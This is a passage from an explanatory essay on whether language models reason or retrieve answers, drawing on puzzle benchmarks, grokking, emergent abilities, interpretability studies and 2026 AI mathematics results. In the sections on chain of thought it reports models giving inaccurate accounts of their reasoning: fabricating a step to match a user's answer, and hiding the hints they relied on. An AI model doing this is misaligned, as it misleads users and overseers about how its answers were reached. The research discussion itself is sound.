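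The retrieval view doesn't explain every odd result. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that models playing well-known games from economics retrieve the textbook solution, and proposes rewording the games to see whether the models' choices change. That would be a useful test, but a figure in the same survey counts against the theory. The textbook solution to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The model may have retrieved something else, such as advice to be nice, but a theory that allows for this doesn't predict much.

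### The puzzle dispute of 2025

In June 2025, an Apple team that included Mirzadeh and several of the same colleagues reported a more dramatic failure in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

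The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As they approached that point, the reasoning models started writing less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help.

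The result that best fits the retrieval view comes from River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who can be left together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web may contain few examples with more than two pairs.

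Critics quickly found problems with the experiment. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' token limits. At ten tokens per move, 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens. The models had also failed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds three. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, but this is weaker evidence because that program is a standard textbook exercise.

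*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the puzzles and found that each side was partly right. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, so a lack of output space can't fully explain the difficulty.

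Even a real collapse doesn't show that a model lacks the method. If it makes each move correctly with probability 1 − e, the probability of getting through m moves without a mistake is:

(1 − e)ᵐ

With an error rate of one in a thousand moves, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is about 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and practically zero for fifteen. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly would probably make mistakes too. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which remains the strangest part of the Apple results.

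### Puzzles in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, and their scores are little guide to how current ones perform. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none, and OpenAI's o3 solved 3% in early 2025, but success rates rose steeply from November 2025.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) records an even faster change. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the puzzles in three sets of 200: very hard sudokus, snowflake-shaped sudokus and mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard snowflake sudokus almost every time, in under a minute. The comparison is inexact because the two rounds used different versions of the snowflake puzzles. The hard sudokus remained difficult, and Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of 50.

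A program generated the snowflake puzzles, so their solutions are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models may well have learned general sudoku techniques from that data, as people learn them from books, but they still had to apply them to a new grid.

People have been posting riddles online with their answers for decades. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested models on puzzles written by people. Of the 193 puzzles that every model could attempt without a technical error, Opus 5.5 solved 139, and 17 were solved by no model. Only three of those 17 were among the 75 riddles. The hardest puzzles tended to hide information in their presentation. The retrieval view would predict roughly this pattern, though hidden messages are hard for people too.

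None of these benchmarks includes new problems that look like familiar ones, so they don't replace the kiwi test. But they show that it was a mistake to treat the failures of 2025 as permanent limits.

### People make similar mistakes

Human reasoning also depends on content. In experiments by Evans and colleagues in 1983, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions, such as that some millionaires are not rich. An example of the first kind is that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

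Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same effect in models. They used three kinds of logic problem and varied whether the content agreed with common beliefs, conflicted with them or was nonsense. Models and people both tended to do better when the content supported the logical answer.

Familiar content leads people astray too, so a model's similar mistakes don't show that it can't reason. But they also don't show that models and people make these mistakes for the same reason. Models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes. A system that only retrieved would also do better with familiar content, so both sides can explain the result.

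Floridi and colleagues think the important difference is that people can learn to recognise fallacies. They cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt asked for a critique. But if asking for a critique was enough to make the models do better, they already had some ability to detect fallacies but weren't using it, which is also true of many people.

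Tests with nonsense words are more informative than shared mistakes. A model that correctly judges an argument about "blickets" and "daxes" can't be relying on training text about blickets. It may be relying on the many arguments of the same form in its training data, but logic students also learn from examples.

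## Views between degree and kind

Some people reject the choice between degree and kind. One view is that a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Another is that models reason, but in their own way. A third is that the two sides mostly mean different things by "reasoning".

### When more becomes different

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued in his *Science of Logic* (1812–1816) that a change in quantity can turn into a change in quality. Freezing water was one of his examples, and Adler later used ice and water to illustrate a superficial difference of kind.

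The physicist Philip Anderson applied a similar idea to science as a whole in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how very large collections of particles behave. New properties appear at each level of complexity, so he thought psychology was not just applied biology. He ended with a well-known exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that they have more money. Both could be right, since enough money changes what a person can do.

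### A clock with 113 hours

A small experiment shows how a threshold can work inside a neural network. The task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network of the same general type as a language model on 30% of these sums. It soon got all of its training sums right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

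Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. To add two numbers, you turn through the first angle and then through the second. If you go past a full turn, you have automatically taken away 113. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines two numbers using identities that many people learn at school:

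cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b on the clock gets the highest score. The frequency k sets how far each step of one moves around the circle, and αₖ is the network's weight for that frequency. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

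Using one frequency would leave some near ties. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. Adding all five frequencies with equal weights gives the right answer a score of 5 and that wrong answer a score of about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

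Knowing the method let them look for it at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them. Training had three phases:

- **Up to about 1,400 passes.** The network memorised its training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400.** The circuit for adding angles gradually formed. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.) Removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's answers on the training sums, but its results on unseen sums hardly changed.
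- **From 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised answers faded away, and the results on unseen sums suddenly improved.

The memorised answers faded because the training procedure penalised large weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to the general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicated the result, attributes the timing of the switch to the memorised answers, which interfere with the general method until it is strong enough to compete with them.

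This fits Economos's formula well. P is the strength of the circuit relative to the memorised answers, N is the point at which it can compete, and Q is the ability to answer unseen sums. The ability forms over most of the first 10,000 or so passes, though it would seem to appear suddenly at the end of them to someone watching only the test results. Halfway through training, the network partly retrieves its answers and partly computes them, so there is no yes-or-no answer to which it does.

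The experiment fits Hegel's idea less neatly. Memorising sums and computing them with trigonometry are different methods, and adding more entries to a memorised list does not turn the first into the second. Each method's contribution to the output changed gradually. Someone who thinks retrieval and reasoning differ in kind could accept this, as long as they also accept that a single system can move from one to the other in small steps.

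### Are the jumps real?

Language models also seem to gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right, and accuracy rose sharply only in the version with 13 billion weights.

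Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the cause was the model's basic design or its training. Google's PaLM later beat chance once it had 540 billion weights, without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested. Theokay earlier failure was therefore due to the model's size rather than to the kind of system it was.

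In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps may be a "mirage" created by the choice of measure, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the test gives no credit for partly correct answers, the model's score is:

p⁵

When p, the chance of getting each digit right, is 0.5, the model gets 3% of whole answers right. At 0.8 it gets 33%, and at 0.95 it gets 77%. A steady improvement on single digits therefore looks sudden when only whole answers are scored.

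Wei and colleagues had similarly noticed that, on six tasks where small models scored close to chance, the probability those models gave to the right answer was already improving. But they didn't think this fully explained the jumps in scores, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, where there are no partly correct answers.

Smooth measures can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a model can give more probability to right answers without getting better at telling them from wrong ones. If a model learns only that every answer is A, B, C or D, the probability it gives to the right letter might rise from almost nothing to a quarter, but it is still guessing. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adds that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still jumps under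 measures meant to smooth it out.

More recent work suggests that chance is involved. Networks start with random weights, and the same training can succeed from one starting point and fail from another. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks most networks do either well or badly, with few in between. Larger networks are more likely to do well. Researchers who train only one network of each size may see a jump at the first size that happens to succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined small models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required.

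Some jumps in ability probably come from strict marking, while others really happen in individual networks, even though the chance of a jump increases smoothly with size. This doesn't settle whether models differ from people in degree or in kind, because a sudden change can have a gradual cause, as when steadily cooling water freezes, and gradual improvement can still take a model from being unable to do a task to being able to do it.

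Failure to predict an ability is not good evidence that the ability is something new, because predictions depend on what the forecasters know. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can often trace a surprising ability to the training data. It isn't very mysterious that a model that has read thousands of chess games can suggest plausible moves.

On the threshold view, only graded properties change underneath, as gradualists hold, but the result can be new and need its own description, as the other side holds. The view rejects only the claim that the difference is radical. It doesn't specify where the threshold for reasoning is, or whether any model has passed it.

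### Reasoning in a different way

A person adding 100 and 50 on the 113-hour clock would subtract 113 from 150 to get 37. The network also gets 37, but by combining sines and cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings used different mechanisms for the same sums. Language models may likewise reason, but not in the way people do.

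Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend an intermediate view in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They say that models which write a chain of thought imitate people thinking out loud and can correct themselves along the way. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that imitation can be enough for this. They count simulated reasoning as a subset of what people do when they reason, one that doesn't require understanding. They think its lack of common sense makes it brittle.

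Some people who think the difference is neither purely one of degree nor purely one of kind compare language models with human learners. Children copy other people's ways of reasoning before they know why those ways work, and adults often use rules of thumb without grasping the principles behind them. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that reasoning always requires understanding. If a student solves equations by a method she has only ever copied, most teachers would say that she is reasoning to some extent, even if they wanted her to understand it better.

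Kempt and Lavie's argument depends heavily on the definition, though. Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up every reply, also solves problems. To exclude it, they need to explain what makes an intellectual capacity a system's own, which brings back the question of how the system works inside.

They also mention a result that doesn't fit their account very well. On some tasks, a model can replace its chain of thought with meaningless filler and still get the right answer, although it fails if it writes nothing before its answer. The filler gives the model more room to compute, but it contains no reasoning, so the model can't be solving the problem by imitating someone's spoken reasoning.

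In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) argues that models equal or surpass people on many language tasks but process language differently. He also thinks they are mostly less efficient than people at learning to reason and at applying what they learn to new cases. He rejects both the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which merely repeat their training data, and the view that they have general intelligence.

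Lappin's best evidence comes from experiments in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. When people read other text before a sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, so bad sentences seem better and good ones worse. This hardly happens when they see a picture first. Models' ratings are close to people's overall, but they do shift towards the middle after a picture. Lappin reports the suggestion that people ignore the picture when they judge the sentence, whereas the model processes both together. If so, similar ratings can come from different processes.

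Lappin also describes an apparent difference that disappeared. In 2022, researchers found that several models did worse than chance at choosing the verb in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". But the people in such experiments had received instructions, unlike the models. When Lampinen first gave a model called Chinchilla two example sentences, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger version did better on almost all the sentences.

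Lappin's argument about reasoning is less convincing. It relies heavily on results from older models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and the study of planning problems he cites didn't test people. One of those problems was to find the shortest route through a set of points, which people also find hard. The results don't show that current models are worse than people at unfamiliar problems, and the OpenAI model's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is some evidence that they aren't.

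The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also thinks models work differently from people. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says many people call AI an alien kind of intelligence because it learns and reasons in ways that are "just really different" from ours. She still thinks the model did something creative when it brought together two separate parts of mathematics to solve the unit distance problem.

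Mitchell thinks understanding has many dimensions. A model may write a beautiful short story and then give strange answers to questions about it, so it understands the story in one way but not in another. Deep understanding might just mean understanding something along many of these dimensions. On this view, understanding is a matter of degree, but there is no single scale that runs from machines to people.

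She is mainly concerned that researchers often test models badly. She compares AI research with Clever Hans, a German horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the person asking the question, or when that person didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching people's faces for small signs that he should stop tapping.

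Models need the same kind of check. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams and could still answer them when researchers took the diagrams away. Lappin reports a similar result in medicine. Claude 3.5 scored 76.8% on a set of quizzes about brain scans, better than two of three human experts. It scored the same without the scans, so it was probably relying on the written descriptions of symptoms.

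These experiments show that a model can get the right answer in an unexpected way, but not that its way is always different from ours. Mitchell says nobody really knows how the model solved the unit distance problem, because we can't yet see enough of what happens inside it. If so, we also don't know how different its method was from a mathematician's.

More direct evidence about everyday inference comes from *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one example, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn he will get €50, and the lawn has not been mowed. People tend to conclude that Paul didn't get the money, although this doesn't follow logically, because he might have earned it in some other way. In another example, Mary says that if John is hungry,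 there is pizza in the oven, and John is not hungry. People tend to conclude that there is pizza anyway.

Some models followed the logic exactly and missed what people would infer from the conversation, while others interpreted every sentence the same way. Following the logic exactly is still reasoning, and a lawyer might read a contract that way, but it suggests that models and people can use the same sentence differently. This difference may not last, since the models varied a lot and Morosi and colleagues describe the ability to make these inferences as still emerging.

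The view that models reason in their own way accepts the gradualist's claim that they really do reason, and the other side's claim that they don't do it as we do. The implications of the second claim are less clear. If models only use a different method, as aeroplanes fly differently from birds, their reasoning could still be as good as ours or better. If they lack understanding, as Kempt and Lavie think, then people have a property that models don't, and the question is again whether that difference is radical.

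### How much of the dispute is about words?

In 1984, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Two people can agree about everything a submarine does and still disagree about whether to call it swimming. Their dispute is verbal, meaning it is only about how to use a word.

Millière and Buckner think the debate about whether language models reason is "characteristically muddled by potential verbal disputes". They think the case that models reason is weak on demanding accounts of reasoning, such as Boghossian's, but that evidence for it is growing on less demanding accounts, which concern only how a system gets from premises to a conclusion.

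One way to tell whether a dispute is only about a word is to ban the word, a method the philosopher David Chalmers described in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). In this case, both sides have to say what they think without using "reasoning" or a close substitute such as "inference". If they then agree, the dispute was about the word, and if not, the disagreement that remains is what they were really arguing about.

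Kempt and Lavie say that models reason, while Boghossian says that machine inferences are "out". Both claims can be restated without the words "reason" and "inference". Kempt and Lavie say that models can solve problems by writing and correcting a series of steps, without understanding them. Boghossian says that we don't hold machines responsible for how well they get from premises to conclusions. Each side could accept the other's claim, so on this point they don't disagree about what models do, though they may disagree about which of these facts is more important.

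Dropping the word "reasoning" gives a different result for Shalizi and someone who thinks that models work things out. They still disagree about what happens when a problem is unlike anything in the training data, and about which similarities between problems a model picks up on. These disagreements are factual, and experiments can help to settle them.

Ross's disagreement with most scientists would also remain if the word "add" were banned. People who accept the same account of how the small network gets 37 from 100 and 50 might still disagree about whether it adds, and for most of them that is a choice of words. But Ross thought that something immaterial happens when a person adds, and that no arrangement of matter could do it. No experiment on the network would test that claim.

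Banning a disputed word may not settle an argument, because people can reintroduce it under another name, such as "really understands". It may be necessary to ban several words in turn. The choice of word can also have practical consequences. If a company advertises that its model reasons, customers may expect the model to handle unfamiliar problems. A dispute over whether the company should use the word is then partly about whether the model is reliable, and it would be clearer to argue about reliability directly.

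The philosopher Tim Crane has a similar complaint about the word "intelligence". His interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, presents arguments about intelligence as hiding others we should be having. In those other arguments, Crane holds that AI systems are just computers, and Arnold takes his case to assume that anything with a mind must have a point of view. Hundreds of thousands of people may be using the same model at once, so it is hard to say whose point of view it would have. Two people could disagree about that without using the word "intelligence".

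The verbal view allows that each side may be right in its own sense of "reasoning", and that neither has shown the other to be wrong. Factual questions would still remain, and Millière and Buckner say that progress requires both clearer concepts and experiments. Once two people agree that "reasoning" means taking steps that follow a general procedure, whether a particular model takes such steps is a factual question, and the model's answers alone may not settle it.

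## Whether the models retrieve answers or compute them

A ten-year-old who hears "7 × 8" will probably give the answer from memory. She will probably have to work out 36 + 59, though she may use sums she knows by heart, such as 6 + 9. Most calculation, by people or machines, mixes recall and computation like this. People disagree about where language models' answers to harder questions come from.

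If a model retrieves an answer, the training documents that contributed most to it should contain that answer or something close to it. If the model computes the answer, those documents should show how to solve that type of problem, and the same ones should matter for many different questions. Inside the network, retrieval should look like a direct link from question to answer, while computation should produce intermediate results, and changing one of these should change the final answer to match. A system that only retrieves should also fail on problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

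"Something close to it" needs a limit. Nearly every new proof uses old methods, so if a shared method were enough, mathematicians would be retrieving nearly every proof they write. A fairer standard is that someone could get the answer from the stored material with small changes, such as new names or numbers.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes much the same point about pattern matching that Millière and Buckner made about next-token prediction. Kelly uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. "Pattern matching" describes only the task. Retrieval and computation are competing claims about the algorithm, so the evidence has to come from the trained model.

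### Tracing an answer to its sources

In principle, engineers could find out which documents a model relied on by removing each one and training the model again. With billions of documents, that is hopeless. Influence functions, the kind of method Shalizi appeals to, estimate the effect from a model that engineers have already trained:

influence(d, a) ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the direction to change the weights to make document d more likely, and g(a) is the corresponding direction for answer a. H describes how sharply the training penalty rises when the weights move in each direction. The score is high when learning the document would also make the answer more likely.

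Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion weights. In the smaller models, the most influential documents tended to share words with the answer, while in the largest they more often shared a theme. The influence was also spread over many documents, which is evidence against copying from a few. But one result looks very much like retrieval, because a document that gave the same fact with its parts in the opposite order had almost no influence. A person who understands that George Washington was the first US president also knows that the first US president was George Washington.

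Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared facts with reasoning directly. They took two models from the company Cohere and scored 5 million training documents for their influence on factual questions and on simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Then they checked how often the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for a question:

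| | Model with 7 billion weights | Model with 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 37% |
| Mathematical questions | 7% | 0% |

Documents that mattered for one slope problem usually mattered for the others too, and many of them contained a formula or code for calculating slopes. But each factual question had largely its own set of documents. So the same model seems to have retrieved facts and applied procedures to math problems. The math problems were easy, and Ruis and colleagues scored only a small sample of the training text, so they could have missed some documents containing the answers. But the same sample contained the answers to many of the factual questions.

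There is also a limit on how much a model can store. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. If engineers train it on 15 trillion tokens, it has room for:

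29 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 15 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Even very good compression needs a bit or two per token to store ordinary text exactly, so the model could keep roughly a thousandth of its training text. That portion probably includes text that occurs often. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, an essay on creativity in AI, mentions that people have prompted models to reproduce passages of Harry Potter word for word. Models can probably reproduce Euclid's proofs from memory too, which is one reason the fifteen matching proofs are such weak evidence about whether models retrieve answers or compute them.

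Kelly draws a different lesson from compression. A compressed record of human writing preserves how people support their claims, but not the link between a particular claim and its evidence. That would explain how a model can write a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Kelly concludes that a model can reproduce the way people reason "without occupying the epistemic position of a reasoner". This argument is convincing for remembered facts, but much less so for a proof, where the support for each step is written out.

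### Inside the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is still the most detailed study of the inner workings of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a copy of the model in which more interpretable components, called features, replaced parts of the network, and they traced how these affected one another. Then they changed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the tracing suggested.

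Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as we would expect if it was computing the answer from the state. But they also found a weaker direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using both routes at once.

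In another test, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the finished line ended with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Although the model produces one token at a time, a rhyme it had represented in advance affected the words leading up to it.

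The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the total, and the other found the last digit by looking up 6 + 9 in a stored table of single-digit sums, like the child's. Together they gave 95. The same table was also active in text with no plus sign, such as citations where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. Looking up 6 + 9 = 15 is retrieval, but using that stored sum to predict the year of a volume looks much more like applying a general method.

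When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the explanation taught in schools, which involves carrying the one. It seems to have learned this explanation from people, while the different method it actually used came from practice.

These findings come from examples that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out parts of the computation. Kelly objects more broadly that a list of circuits no more explains a whole model than a parts list explains an engine. That is fair, but a few well-tested exceptions are enough to refute the general claim that models only retrieve answers.

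Smaller networks allow more complete explanations, as with the one that learned to add on a clock. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small network on short programs such as this one:

a = 5; c = 7; b = a; d = b; what is d?

To find that d is 5, you have to follow the chain from d to b to a and ignore c. The programs had chains of up to four steps, along with irrelevant ones. The network first guessed numbers at random, then used a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and eventually learned to follow the chains. Interventions on its internal activity showed that some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, passed values from one variable to the next. The network could not have memorised the answers, because there are far too many possible programs.

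World knowledge can interfere with this kind of general procedure. Kim, Valentino and Freitas examined how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes arguments of the form "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are". The correct answer is C, but the model could easily repeat B because "A are B" appeared earlier in the argument. They found a circuit that suppresses B in favor of C, whatever the letters stand for. They also found that other attention heads, which carry world knowledge, partly contaminated the result. This gives a mechanism for the mistakes that Lampinen and colleagues observed in models and people. A model can have a procedure that works on form alone and still get the answer wrong because other parts of the network promote a conclusion that sounds true.

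But the circuit worked only for the types of syllogism on which the models already did fairly well, and Kim and colleagues did not regard it as a general grasp of logic. A person who can follow "all A are B" but is confused by "no A are B" has learned a little about inference.

### What the written steps do

A chain of thought gives a model more steps in which to work out an answer. Imagine five cups on a table and a long list of swaps. You can find where every cup ends up by writing down the arrangement after each swap. A language model that answers immediately has to work out the final arrangement in a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, such a network cannot solve problems of this type when the list can be arbitrarily long. With enough written steps, the same kind of network can solve any problem that an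 ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A chain of thought can carry out a real computation, but it is harder to tell whether a particular chain does, because models can write steps that have little to do with their answers. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number and ended with multiplying by five. Haiku could not work out the cosine, but the prompt said that the user had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the tracing showed that it had got this number by working backwards from the user's answer.

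In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chain of thought read as if the model had reached the answer by reasoning.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to write out a search for a path through a maze and then give the path. The networks often found a correct path after writing an invalid search. They also trained other networks on mazes paired with searches from different mazes. These networks did about as well as the ones trained on correct searches, and sometimes better on unfamiliar mazes.

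That makes it harder to learn how a model reasons from what it writes, but it is poor evidence for retrieval. A program had generated the mazes, so no network could have looked up the paths, and the correct ones must have come from some computation that the written search did not describe. People's explanations can fail in a similar way. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality.

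In mathematics, the final proof matters more than the notes, because a valid proof supports its conclusion however the prover found it, and a computer can check the proof.

### Problems nobody had solved

It isn't always obvious whether a problem is new. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Paul Erdős's open problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of these problems, pointed out that the model had found existing papers with the solutions. GPT-5's search was useful, but it was retrieval. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of these years earlier.

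First Proof uses unpublished research questions so that models can't simply retrieve the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best model in a later round scored six out of ten. A system that could only find answers already written down would not have solved that many. The model still fell short of top mathematicians, but that comparison was soon out of date.

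On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have n switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". Can you set the switches so that every condition holds? Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. There are cleverer methods, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists,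 OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps whose exponent grows no faster than a constant times:

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. It shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 switches and still a half when the number of switches has 78 digits. The result disproves the hypothesis, though it has no practical use so far.

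An internal Claude model found the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the core of it without human input, according to Anthropic. The site that hosts the paper labels it as mostly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by humans. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the same conclusion within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another from late November.

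Also in October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two similar assumptions. They simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One assumption concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that nobody could improve the exponent, but it is now 1.9992. On a list of a million numbers, this would reduce the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring constant factors. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

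These tiny improvements are informative because a model used them to disprove the usual view. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a draft from two years earlier that calls both assumptions widely believed. The draft's reasons are mainly that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, along with the writer's own opinion. A model that returned the usual view would have repeated that no such methods exist. Models often made this kind of mistake on the altered puzzles of earlier years, giving the familiar answer when it was wrong.

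djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the change without relying on the companies' own lists. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. He also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might only require trying a great many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

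None of this shows how the models found their proofs. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. We can be confident that the answers were new, but we have to look at a proof to see how much else was new.

### The Riemann hypothesis

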